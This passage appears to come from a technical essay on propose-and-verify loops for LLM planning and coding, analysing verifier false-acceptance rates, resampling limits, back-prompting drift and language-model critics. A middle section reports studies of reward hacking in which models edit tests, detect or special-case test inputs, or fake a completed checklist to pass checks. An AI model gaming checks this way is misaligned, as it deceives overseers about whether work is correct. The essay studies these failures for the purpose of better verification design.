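The formula assumes that, on a given task, *p*, *t* and *f* are the same on every try, whatever happened on earlier tries. This assumption fails if the proposer keeps writing nearly the same plan and VAL keeps rejecting it for the same reason. Ten tries are then little more likely than one to produce an accepted plan. Iyengar's model leaves out such duplicates, and he warns that they may bias its predictions, especially when *N* is large. Back-prompting also breaks the assumption, because a critique is supposed to change the next proposal.

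Even when tries on each task are independent, a success rate averaged over tasks can overstate the benefit of repeated sampling. On the benchmark MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries would be 96%. Iyengar calculates 61% from the measured rates, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Gemma-7B mostly failed on the same problems, which limits the benefit of adding it as a second model.

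The false acceptance rate also varies from task to task, and the same average can lead to very different accuracy. Suppose *p* is 0.005 on every task. If *f* is 0.02 on every task, the ceiling is 20%. If the critics are instead perfect on 49 tasks out of 50 and accept every answer on the fiftieth, the average *f* is still 0.02, but the system gets 98% of its tasks right given enough tries.

Missing constraints probably concentrate a verifier's errors on a few problems in this way. A budget critic that ignores hotel prices does no harm where every hotel is cheap, but it may pass most of the wrong plans for a trip to an expensive city. Its average error rate can then look low even though it is unreliable for that city. Iyengar found a similar pattern in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. For most problems, the tests shown to contestants accepted no wrong programs, but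 for a few they accepted many.

Once the formula allows for differences between tasks, it describes real tests fairly well. Iyengar fitted it to small samples of programs, then predicted success for many more tries, up to 8,192 on CodeContests. The predictions were off by about two percentage points on average. A simple fitted curve did only slightly worse, so the result supports the formula but doesn't prove its assumptions.

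### Unit tests as critics

The best-known evidence on the precision ceiling comes from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). The study used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, whose original unit tests are rather sparse. Other researchers had published extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests. The study used the original tests as the critic and the extended tests to check whether accepted programs were really correct.

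One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. An accepted program picked out the right numbers but converted them to integers, so it would return 2.5 as 2. The original tests contained only integers and could not detect this error. Another program, meant to sort number words such as "three" and "one", kept only one copy of each repeated word.

Stroebl and colleagues used at least 200 programs per task from each model for HumanEval+ and at least 50 for MBPP+. The accepted programs of weaker models were wrong more often than those of stronger models, and the relationship was roughly linear across several model families. If 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, extra attempts cannot bring it level with a stronger model that writes a correct program 85% of the time on a single attempt. Several models in the study were unable to match GPT-4o's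 single-attempt accuracy for this reason.

#### When to stop

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when wrong answers do damage. They scored a correct program as 1 and no answer as 0, and subtracted a fixed penalty for an accepted wrong program, with no penalty for computing time. They shuffled each model's 200 programs per task a thousand times and calculated the average reward for every limit on the number of attempts.

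The best limit on attempts was often below ten. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero, so the user would do better not to ask the model at all.

The table of easy and hard tasks shows why there is a best limit on the number of rounds. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a correct one does good, another round is worth running only when the precision of the answers accepted in that round is above *c*/(1 + *c*). For *c* = 4 the threshold is 80%. Precision in the table is 85% in round 3 and 76% in round 4, so the loop should stop after three rounds. For *c* = 1 the threshold is 50%, and the loop should stop after six.

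Stroebl and colleagues build a similar model with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. The language model solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard tasks 13% of the time, and the critic accepts a quarter of wrong programs. Precision is 84% in round 1, 58% in round 2 and 42% in round 3. It falls much faster than in the earlier table because few easy tasks remain after round 1.

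The results differ a good deal between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts. For the Code Llama and Command models it rose slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile, particularly when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference. Because models differ, the limit of "fewer than ten" attempts is not a general rule, and a team would need to find the right limit for its own proposer, its tasks and the harm its mistakes would do.

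There are other reasons for caution. Some of the tasks are ambiguous about unusual inputs, so the extended tests may fail a program that handles them reasonably. The models are old, but the ceiling follows from the formula and applies to a newer model too, as long as some of its wrong programs pass the tests.

Among the accepted programs, the wrong ones tended to be worse written, for instance by ignoring a requested naming convention. A soft critic that checks style might therefore catch some errors that the tests miss, although Stroebl and colleagues did not try this.

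In a survey of earlier work, they list the travel-planning system of Gundawar and colleagues among those with imperfect verifiers. That fits, since its critics leave out some costs, such as admission fees.

### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

Researchers use "false positive rate" for two different quantities. One is *f*, the chance that the critics accept a wrong answer. The other is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which equals 1 minus the precision:

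*f*(1 − *p*) / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

As proposers improve, these two rates can move in opposite directions. Iyengar calculated *f* for 17 models on HumanEval and found that it rises with ability. The original tests missed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Yet Stroebl and colleagues found that a stronger model's accepted programs are wrong less often.

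An example with those two values of *f* shows how both can be true. The values of *p* are invented, *t* is 1, and each model writes 1,000 programs:

| | Weak proposer | Strong proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a program is correct (*p*) | 10% | 90% |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| Chance that a wrong program passes (*f*) | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 13.5 | 31 |
| Correct programs accepted | 100 | 900 |
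| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

The strong proposer makes so few mistakes that its accepted programs are more reliable, even though each mistake is about twenty times as likely to pass. The ratio of wrong to correct answers among those accepted is (*f*/*t*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*, so a better proposer could instead produce less reliable accepted answers if *f* rose fast enough.

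Iyengar describes the rise in *f* as a replication of what Stroebl and colleagues reported, but their main result concerns the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which falls with ability. His HumanEval and MBPP figures come from reanalyzing the programs they published. The independent evidence comes from CodeContests, where he ran 80,403 programs from three models and *f* again rose with ability.

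His study covers seven benchmarks in mathematics, science questions and programming, and in several of them, difficulty choosing a correct answer limits success more than difficulty producing one. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's chance of producing at least one correct answer reaches 98% with enough samples, but the accuracy of taking the most common answer stays near 43%. Picking the answer that an automatic scorer rated highest worked well on one set of mathematics problems (86–93% correct) but badly on graduate-level science questions (about 43%), where a single language-model judge did better.

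#### Why better proposers make mistakes that are harder to catch

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a similar rise in *f* when language models acted as the critics. They had 15 models judge one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B wrongly accepted 32% of the incorrect solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. To check whether this was because strong models fail on different, trickier problems, Zhou and colleagues compared the models only on problems that every one of them sometimes got wrong, and the difference remained.

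They attribute this to the kind of mistake each model makes. Weak models contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, producing a tidy solution with a wrong answer. Something similar may happen with plans. A weak proposer might break a precondition that VAL checks, while a strong one might satisfy every listed precondition and fail only on a requirement that nobody wrote down. None of these studies tested this on planning tasks.

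If *f* equals *t*, the critics accept wrong answers as often as correct ones, so the precision ceiling falls to *p* and the loop does no better than a single attempt. Suppose Qwen3-32B solved 80% of a set of problems and the critic accepted all its correct solutions. Checking would raise precision to only 83% if *f* were 83%, but to 93% if *f* were 32%. Zhou and colleagues found that checking helps weak and medium models most. On one set of fairly easy problems, GPT-4o's checks reduced Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

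Part of the rise in *f* can come from the critic's cut-off score. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which give each answer a score instead of a verdict. With a fixed cut-off, 16 of them let through more wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models. Resetting the cut-off so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed reduced that number to 9, about what chance would produce. An operator can reset a cut-off when the proposer changes, but a unit test or a VAL check has no cut-off to reset.

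A team that replaces its proposer therefore has to measure *f* again. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that the test must use the proposer's own mistakes, because critics that catch random or artificial errors may still miss the ones this proposer tends to make. It also warns that critics with shared blind spots add less protection than the same number of independent critics, which matters for repeated votes by language-model judges. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in the training of language models, notes that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. It suggests that these rates may understate how often a model in training finds wrong answers that pass, but says nobody has measured this directly.

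### When the false acceptance rate is zero

If *f* is zero, then *s* = *tp* and the precision ceiling is 100%, provided the critics accept some correct proposals. The chance of success becomes 1 − (1 − *tp*)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. On a hard task with *p* = 0.005 and *t* = 1, the loop finds a correct answer within 100 tries 39% of the time and within 500 tries 92% of the time. Otherwise it returns nothing. Easy tasks still finish first, but an answer accepted in round 10 is as reliable as one accepted in round 1.

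The effect of any positive *f* varies by task because the ceiling depends on how *f* compares with *p*. For any fixed *f* above zero, however small, the ceiling is close to zero on sufficiently hard tasks.

A sound and sufficient set of critics leaves no gap, so *f* is zero for every proposer, including stronger future ones. Testing one proposer and finding no false acceptances is much weaker evidence that there is no gap, because that proposer may not have written a plan that falls in the gap yet, and the next model might.

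Stroebl and colleagues treat mathematical proof checkers as the standard example of a verifier that never accepts an invalid proof. A checker may reject some valid proofs, for example because it runs out of time, but the system can then try again. Retrying fails only if the checker rejects every correct proof the model can write, and Stroebl and colleagues are unsure whether that ever happens in practice. The checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that this statement is what the user meant.

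In Blocks World, VAL accepts no wrong plans (*f* = 0) if the domain file and the goal are right, however many rounds the loop runs. Deleting the precondition `(clear ?x)` from the pick-up action raises *f* to the share of the proposer's wrong plans whose only fault is picking up a block with another one on top. That share could be large if the proposer often omits the step of clearing a block first.

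## Feedback: how critiques steer proposals towards what is unchecked

Under independent sampling, every try is equally likely to produce a wrong plan that the critics would accept. Back-prompting changes this probability from one try to the next, because each repair may break something that no critic checks. The proposer will then get no feedback telling it to restore what it broke.

### A weekend of jazz

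In an invented example, a traveller in Chicago wants to spend Friday to Sunday in New Orleans and hear jazz in the clubs, for at most $700. She doesn't drive, and the clubs open at nine in the evening. Four critics, each sound for its own property, test whether flights, room and meals fit the budget, whether the stay meets the room's minimum, whether every flight, room and restaurant appears in the data, and whether the trip ends in Chicago.

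| Round | Flights | Room for two nights | Meals | Total | Critics' verdict | Can she hear jazz? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $380 | $340, near the clubs | $120 | $840 | $140 over budget | Yes |
| 2 | $380 | $180, near the clubs | $120 | $680 | Room requires three nights | Yes |
| 3 | $380 | $270, near the clubs | $120 | $770 | $70 over budget | Yes |
| 4 | $380 | $150, 60 km outside the city | $120 | $650 | Approved | No |

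The last bus to the room proposed in round 4 leaves at seven. A taxi costs $130 a night, which would push the trip well over budget, but the budget critic doesn't include taxi fares.

Every critique in the table is correct, but none covers the room's location because no critic tests it. In round 4 the proposer could have kept the $270 room and switched to dawn flights for $290, for a total of $680. The critics would have approved that plan too, and the traveller would have heard the jazz she wanted. The example assumes that the proposer instead makes the smaller edit and swaps the room again.

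A language model's first draft would rarely put a jazz lover 60 km from the clubs, since few itineraries in its training data are like that. The false acceptance rate measured on first drafts might therefore be close to zero. But by round 4 the critiques have ruled out three sensible rooms, and the model is now likely to choose the distant one.

Let *a* be the chance that the next draft is correct and accepted, and *b* the chance that it is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted drafts that are correct is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Under independent sampling, this share is the fixed precision ceiling. A critique can change both *a* and *b*. If it raises *a* from 5% to 20% and *b* from 2% to 20%, the loop accepts a draft in 40% of rounds instead of 7%, but precision falls from 71% to 50%. An operator who watches only the acceptance rate will miss the drop in precision and think the feedback is working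 well.

Mistaken complaints can also do damage, because the proposer will probably change a good plan if a critic rejects it. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to refactor programs further (tidy the code without changing what it does). Over 3,000 turns, none of the five models tested stopped, though the researchers had expected a capable agent to do so once the code was clean.

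### When an objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse an extreme form of this trade. In their model a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, but gives a machine an objective that covers only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. They assume that:

- the person's utility rises with every attribute, and the objective rises with every attribute it covers;
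- the attributes compete for limited resources;
- each attribute has a lowest possible value;
- the machine keeps improving the objective until it reaches the highest value available, or without end if there is none.

Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if a missing attribute were any higher, the machine could score better by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so it would not have settled.

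That need not be a disaster, because the lowest value might be tolerable. But the second theorem shows that the machine will eventually push the person's utility below any level, however low, if some missing attribute can fall far enough and the feasible states at or above any given utility form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, compactness means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the guarantee holds for every incomplete objective only if this condition is met.

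They illustrate this with a recommender system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. If the objective covers only the first two, total utility rises at first and then falls steeply. The same eventually happens if it covers any other pair.

The jazz trip satisfies the assumption about limited resources, because one budget pays for everything, but not the assumption about endless improvement. The budget critic accepts any total up to $700 without favouring a $500 plan, and the loop stops at the first approved plan, so the proposer sacrifices only as much as it needs to. With a limit of $800, the plan from round 3 would have passed and the traveller would have stayed near the clubs. The theorems therefore do not predict ruinous travel plans, but their reasoning suggests that unchecked qualities suffer more as the checked constraints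 tighten.

Unlike the machine in the theorem, a language model also has information about the person's wishes beyond its objective. It receives the request again in every round and has learned what ordinary trips look like, which should pull its drafts back towards sensible plans. The theorem fits better where a search maximises a score and keeps running, as Lee and colleagues' system did on Meeting Planning.

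Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the loss. One is to hold every missing attribute constant, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. In an LLM-Modulo loop, the prompt could tell the proposer to change only what the critique mentions. This works when a repair makes nothing else worse, such as replacing a restaurant that isn't in the data, but saving $140 requires giving something up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also concede that protecting a large set of unlisted attributes is hard.

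The other way is for the person to check the results regularly and update the objective or switch the machine off. This provably helps if the machine wastes no resources, moves slowly enough between inspections, and always works on the attributes that currently matter most to the person relative to the resources they require. In an LLM-Modulo system, the critics stay fixed while the loop runs, and nobody inspects the drafts.

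Tests of what a program does don't measure how its code is organised, so a back-prompting loop that relies on them may neglect it. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), coding agents extended their own programs over several stages, and the structure of the code deteriorated in 77% of runs. Better prompts reduced the initial structural problems by up to 62.3% but did not stop the decline. The agents were responding to new requirements rather than critiques, so the result is only indirect evidence about back-prompting.

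### How much the wording of a critique matters

If proposers mostly ignored the content of critiques, feedback would be little more than another form of sampling. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this by giving GPT-4 less and less information about its mistakes. They used the two Blocks World domains and two puzzles. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. A sound program checked every answer. The figures are percentages of 100 problems solved, with up to 15 rounds:

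| Task | Single attempt | Same prompt again, no feedback | Told only that the answer is wrong | Told the first error | Told all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 28 | 36 | 38 | not tested |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 40 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| Blocks World | 40 | 68 | 60 | 87 | 83 |
| Mystery Blocks World | 4 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from many guesses and a sound critic. On three of the four tasks, GPT-4 did better with 25 tries and no feedback than in any feedback condition. Repeating the prompt also uses fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failed attempt.

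Blocks World is the exception. Resampling raised the score by 28 points, and feedback on the first error raised it by 47. With 100 problems, that difference is too large to attribute to chance.

Gundawar and colleagues compared types of feedback only on Calendar Scheduling, where they found that the content of the feedback matters. GPT-4o-mini did consistently worse when told only that the proposed time didn't work than when given a full list of clashes. Giving it just the first critique worked about as well as giving it the full list.

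The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, reporting one error helps about as much as reporting all of them. The Blocks World and Calendar Scheduling results also agree on whether identifying a specific error works better than only saying that the proposal is wrong.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the sampling method. Gundawar and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so resampling achieves very little and any variety has to come from changes in the prompt. The resampling tests with GPT-4 could work only because its answers varied.

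The tasks also differ in how much a critique narrows the search. If VAL reports that a block isn't clear, the obvious repair is to move whatever is on top of it. If a calendar critic reports that Karen is busy at ten, the proposer can rule out that slot. But recolouring one point of a network to fix one clash may well cause another, and learning that an expression equals 12 gives little idea of how to reach 24. This explanation fits the results, though neither study tested it.

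A system can also steer the proposer without a written critique, by removing options from its data. In Travel Planner, Gundawar and colleagues deleted each lodging from the supplied data once a critic rejected it for its minimum stay, house rules or room type. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from 12.2% to 12.7%.

None of these experiments could detect whether critiques steer proposals towards errors that the verifier misses. Any colouring that passes Stechly and colleagues' checker is correct, and Gundawar and colleagues did not look for faults that their critics missed. The experiments measure how well critiques steer a proposer towards approval. Where critiques do this well, as in Blocks World, they could also steer it towards incorrect plans that a faulty domain file allows.

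### Patches refined against generated tests

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) used a second check from outside the loop on 449 real faults in Python software, to see what the loop's own check missed. For each fault, one existing system wrote a patch (a change to the code) and another wrote a test from the fault's description. The test had to fail on the old code and pass on the patched code.

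If the patch failed the generated test, a language model read the logs and chose whether to revise the patch or the test. The loop ran for up to 15 rounds. It kept a revision that still failed only if the revision improved a score based partly on how many of the changed lines the test ran. Ahmed and colleagues then ran the hidden tests, which the software's developers had written for the real repair, and the regression tests, which check that existing features still work. They call a patch overfitted if it passes the generated test but fails either the hidden tests or the regression tests.

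| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First patches that passed the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, overfitted | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Further patches that passed after refinement | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, overfitted | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |
| All patches that passed | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, overfitted | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

In one case, the administration pages of Django, a web framework, displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotation marks instead of double ones. The first patch failed the generated test, which checked one simple value. The refined patch converted values to JSON and passed, but it showed an empty placeholder for any value it couldn't convert, so users would no longer have seen some data that the old code displayed. The hidden tests required such values to appear in Python's notation.

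Refinement with Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced eight patches that passed every test, but the net gain was five faults out of 449. One of the eight patches was for a fault that already had a patch that passed the hidden tests, and refinement broke two patches that had been correct.

The jump from 21.8% to 63.6% may reflect harder faults rather than the effect of feedback. The loop refined only the 220 faults whose first patch had failed, which are presumably harder than the rest, and accepted answers to hard tasks are wrong more often even without feedback.

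Ahmed and colleagues reduced the feedback in two steps, though they did not resample those 220 faults as a comparison. When they hid the test but kept the other diagnostic information, 13 of 18 newly accepted Claude patches were overfitted (72.2%). When they reported only pass or fail, 8 of 14 were overfitted (57.1%). For GPT-4o the figures were 70.6% and 68.8%. Hiding the test did not reliably help, and each restriction also reduced the number of correct repairs.

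With samples this small, the true rate behind 14 out of 22 could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 80%, so the settings can't be ranked. Still, if the details of the test had been the main thing steering patches towards what it left unchecked, withholding them should have made a visible difference. The results could be explained by hard faults, weak tests and repeated attempts. They are good evidence that refined patches deserve less trust than first ones, but they reveal little about how much of the damage the critiques themselves caused.

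Ahmed and colleagues also replaced the generated tests with the developers' own, which is impossible in practice because those tests don't exist until someone has fixed the bug. With these better critics, the same sort of loop accepted far fewer wrong patches. Only 5.8% of Claude's accepted patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke the regression tests.

Both models are now old. *TDD-Agent* (2026) found that refinement against generated tests raised pass rates for all three models it used, and that most of the useful corrections came in the early and middle rounds. This is compatible with Ahmed and colleagues' results, since a loop can solve more problems while a growing share of its late answers is wrong.

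Current models still write tests with gaps. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran generated test suites against 82,579 patches for 619 faults chosen partly for difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites rejected 88.6% of wrong patches on average, but they rejected every wrong patch for only 47.7% of the faults.

The same suites accepted only half of the correct patches. In one case, the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting listed several addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test did not check the order of the addresses, although the official tests do. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, which nobody had requested. In a refinement loop, that test would have steered a correct patch towards adding the unwanted error message. Lu and colleagues used a fixed collection of patches, so they did not measure how often this happens.

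### Drift and deliberate exploitation

The proposer in the jazz example tries to save money, and its final plan is within budget, so it would pass any accurate budget check. This is an example of drift, where the proposer fixes the stated fault but unintentionally does damage elsewhere. A proposer can also reason about the check itself and write something that passes only because of how that check works. For example, it can read the expected answer in a test and write a program that returns that answer for the test's input.

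In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming problems to contradict the written instructions, for example by changing an expected result from 2 to 3, so that no honest solution could pass. They told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. On these tasks *C* and *I* have no outputs in common, so every program that passes is in the gap.

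GPT-5 passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks that were made impossible by adding a contradictory test, and 76% of those made impossible by changing a single expected value. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test, or that counted the test's calls to a function and returned a different answer on the second. GPT-5 once created a type of error code that compared as equal to any text, so two contradictory assertions both held.

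Models passed contradictory tests more often when they received feedback. Zhong and colleagues compared allowing models a single submission with allowing several and showing them the failed tests after each one. Averaged over all models, the pass rate rose from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on the tasks with contradictory tests. The extra submissions may account for some of both increases, because the study did not test repeated submissions without feedback.

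Users sometimes ask an LLM-Modulo loop for something impossible, such as a $300 trip when the flights alone cost $380. The only right outcome is to return nothing, but each further round gives a plan another chance to pass by exploiting an omission in the verifier. Giving the proposer a way to report the problem can help a lot. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and request human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Stricter instructions also cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on a set of contradictory tasks from another benchmark.

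Zhong and colleagues classify this behaviour as in-context reward hacking, meaning that a model pursues a reward in unintended ways while in use, without further training. They take the term from *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024). *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in an essay-editing experiment with a language model as the critic.

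*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that feedback has an effect beyond that of repeated sampling. In one of its tasks, a model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist so that it appeared to have done work it had not. After each failure, the model saw its reward, reflected on how to improve and tried again with its earlier attempts in context. GPT-4o-mini edited the checklist this way in 2% of these runs, but never in 10,000 independent attempts. Zero in 10,000 implies a rate of at most about 0.03% per attempt. At that rate, independent sampling would need more than 60 attempts to reach 2%, whereas the study's runs on tasks of this kind lasted five or ten.

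Stronger models found the trick far more often, in up to 97% of runs. The task was artificial, since honest work could never earn the reward. Some models that edited the checklist were trying to finish the remaining work rather than deceive, although they had been told in the prompt that it was too late.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play a series of games, each with a planted exploit, and let them keep their memory between games. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to discover the exploit, and were much more likely to use it if they had used it before. Two other models never used it in this setting. Each model had only 20 runs.

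Exploitation is far from universal. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) recorded exploit rates from 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The zero rates are for that benchmark's tasks, which the models could usually complete honestly.

Drift and exploitation can both occur on the same kind of task. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents a specification and visible tests that exercise each feature separately, then runs held-out tests that combine the features. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests were lower, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Some programs had features that worked alone but not together, which could easily be drift. Another program was a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

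Transcripts don't always show which of the two happened. In one impossible task, a test required a database tool to prefer an outdated setting over its replacement, contrary to the instructions. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to satisfy the test and described this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse.

The distinction matters when deciding how much of a check to reveal. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell almost to zero, because a model can't tailor a program to a test it hasn't seen. Ahmed and colleagues also hid their tests, but most of the patches that passed were still wrong, because a weak test can accept a careless patch even if the model hasn't seen the test.

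Zhong and colleagues found that hiding checks also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents built software through a series of requests, and access to the tests from earlier requests raised success by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. The agents could use those tests to see when they had broken existing features and to learn names and conventions that later work relied on. If a travel critic replied only "rejected", the details of its rules would be harder to exploit, but the traveller with $700 could still end up 60 km from the clubs.

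## Language models as critics of style and preference

No critic in the jazz example had a rule about the room's location. Even without one, a language model given the itinerary and the traveller's request might well flag the problem of getting back to her room after the last bus. LLM-Modulo therefore allows language models as critics, but only as soft ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues exclude language models from the hard critics because they are not sound, though they concede that a designer who gives up the correctness guarantee could train one to check plans. They are more willing to use language models as critics of style and preference, since the alternative is often no critic at all. Older planning systems captured style in hand-written rules, but Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Task Success is not Enough* that nobody could write enough rules for a household robot. For example,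 a robot asked for a pair of scissors may hand them over with the points facing the person.

Guan and colleagues treat both this and forcing a cabinet door open as faults of style. A "soft" constraint can therefore matter a great deal to the user. It is often soft only because it is hard to write a program that checks it.

### GPT-4 as a checker of plans and puzzles

The case against language models as hard critics rests largely on experiments with GPT-4. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 as both proposer and critic on 100 Blocks World problems, for up to 15 rounds. Each final plan was then checked with VAL. The loop ended with a valid plan on 55 problems, compared with 40 for a single attempt and 88 with VAL as the critic.

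GPT-4 approved 92 of the 100 final plans, but 38 of those were invalid, and a user would have received them marked as correct. With VAL as the critic, the user would have received 88 correct plans and no plan for the other 12 problems.

Those 38 plans are 84% of the 45 invalid final plans, but this is not GPT-4's false acceptance rate. The loop stopped whenever GPT-4 accepted a wrong plan, so the 45 include every wrong plan it accepted but omit most of those it rejected, because the loop replaced them. Stechly and colleagues measured the rate plan by plan and found that GPT-4 accepted 18.6% of wrong Blocks World plans.

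The two figures are compatible. If the critic accepts 18.6% of wrong plans and its verdicts are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 15 wrong plans is 1 − 0.814¹⁵, or about 95%. It would therefore approve a wrong plan for most of the problems that the proposer can't solve.

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a critic on all four of their tasks:

| Task | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Problems solved, single attempt | Problems solved, GPT-4 as critic |
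|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 79.3% | 10.4% | 5% | 3% |
| Graph colouring | 4.2% | 6.5% | 16% | 2% |
| Blocks World | 84.5% | 18.6% | 40% | 55% |
| Mystery Blocks World | 2.9% | 0.5% | 4% | 0% |

GPT-4's false acceptance rate of 0.5% in Mystery Blocks World is misleading because it also rejected 97% of the correct plans. In graph colouring, it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was correct. The loop then discarded correct colourings and often ran out of rounds with a worse one.

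GPT-4's explanations were unreliable too. In graph colouring, it reported connections that did not exist, often while missing the real clash. On the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong. There is no particular reason to expect a proposer that acts on this feedback to get closer to a correct answer.

Newer models check plans much better, though not soundly. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro agreed with human labels for 720 samples of agents' work 92% of the time when it could see a reference answer, and 81% of the time when it could not. The lower figure is the relevant one for a back-prompting loop, because a designer who already had the right plan would not need a proposer. Disagreements include both false acceptances and false rejections, so the agreement rate does not give the false acceptance rate.

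*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) measures false alarms and missed errors separately. When DeepSeek-R1 flagged an error in a plan for household tasks, it was right 98–100% of the time, but it found only 62–68% of the errors. The best pairing of judge and planner found 90%. A critic like DeepSeek-R1 is useful for feedback but would be unreliable for approving plans, since it misses about a third of the errors.

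The verdicts also vary between runs. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the same plans three times. The share it passed varied by 6.8 percentage points on average across seven tasks, and by 12 points on Meeting Planning. Unlike with VAL, a proposer can sometimes get a rejected plan passed by resubmitting it unchanged to such a critic.

### Advice or a veto

Kambhampati and colleagues' loop stops once the hard critics approve, so a soft critic's feedback is only advice. The guarantee doesn't cover anything that only a soft critic checks.

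Under this stopping rule, the soft critic's comments reach the proposer only when a hard critic has rejected the draft. In 2023, most first drafts failed, so the proposer usually received them. A proposer whose first draft passes the hard critics nine times out of ten receives them in only one run out of ten. Advisory soft critics therefore become less useful as proposers improve, unless the designer changes the rule.

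The obvious change is to give the soft critic a veto. Every plan must still pass the hard critics, so the guarantee on the hard constraints still holds, and the veto can make the returned plans more likely to suit the traveller. Suppose half of the plans that pass the hard critics suit her, and the soft critic accepts 90% of those and 30% of the others. With a veto, the share of returned plans that suit her rises from 50% to 75%.

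That calculation assumes that the soft critic's error rates stay the same while the loop runs, but a veto rewards the proposer for changing them. The proposer writes both the plan and the description of it that a language-model critic reads. If the critic objects to the room outside New Orleans, the proposer can choose another room or add that the current one offers "easy access to the city's legendary jazz scene". That phrase wouldn't affect a budget critic, which only adds up prices. If the soft critic only gives advice, the proposer gains nothing by winning it over, because the loop doesn't need its approval to stop.

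A veto also fails if the critic never approves a plan. Gundawar and colleagues' systems require every critic's approval, but their style critics are programs, which accept any plan that meets the written rule. A language model prompted to find faults will often find some.

### Critics of robot videos

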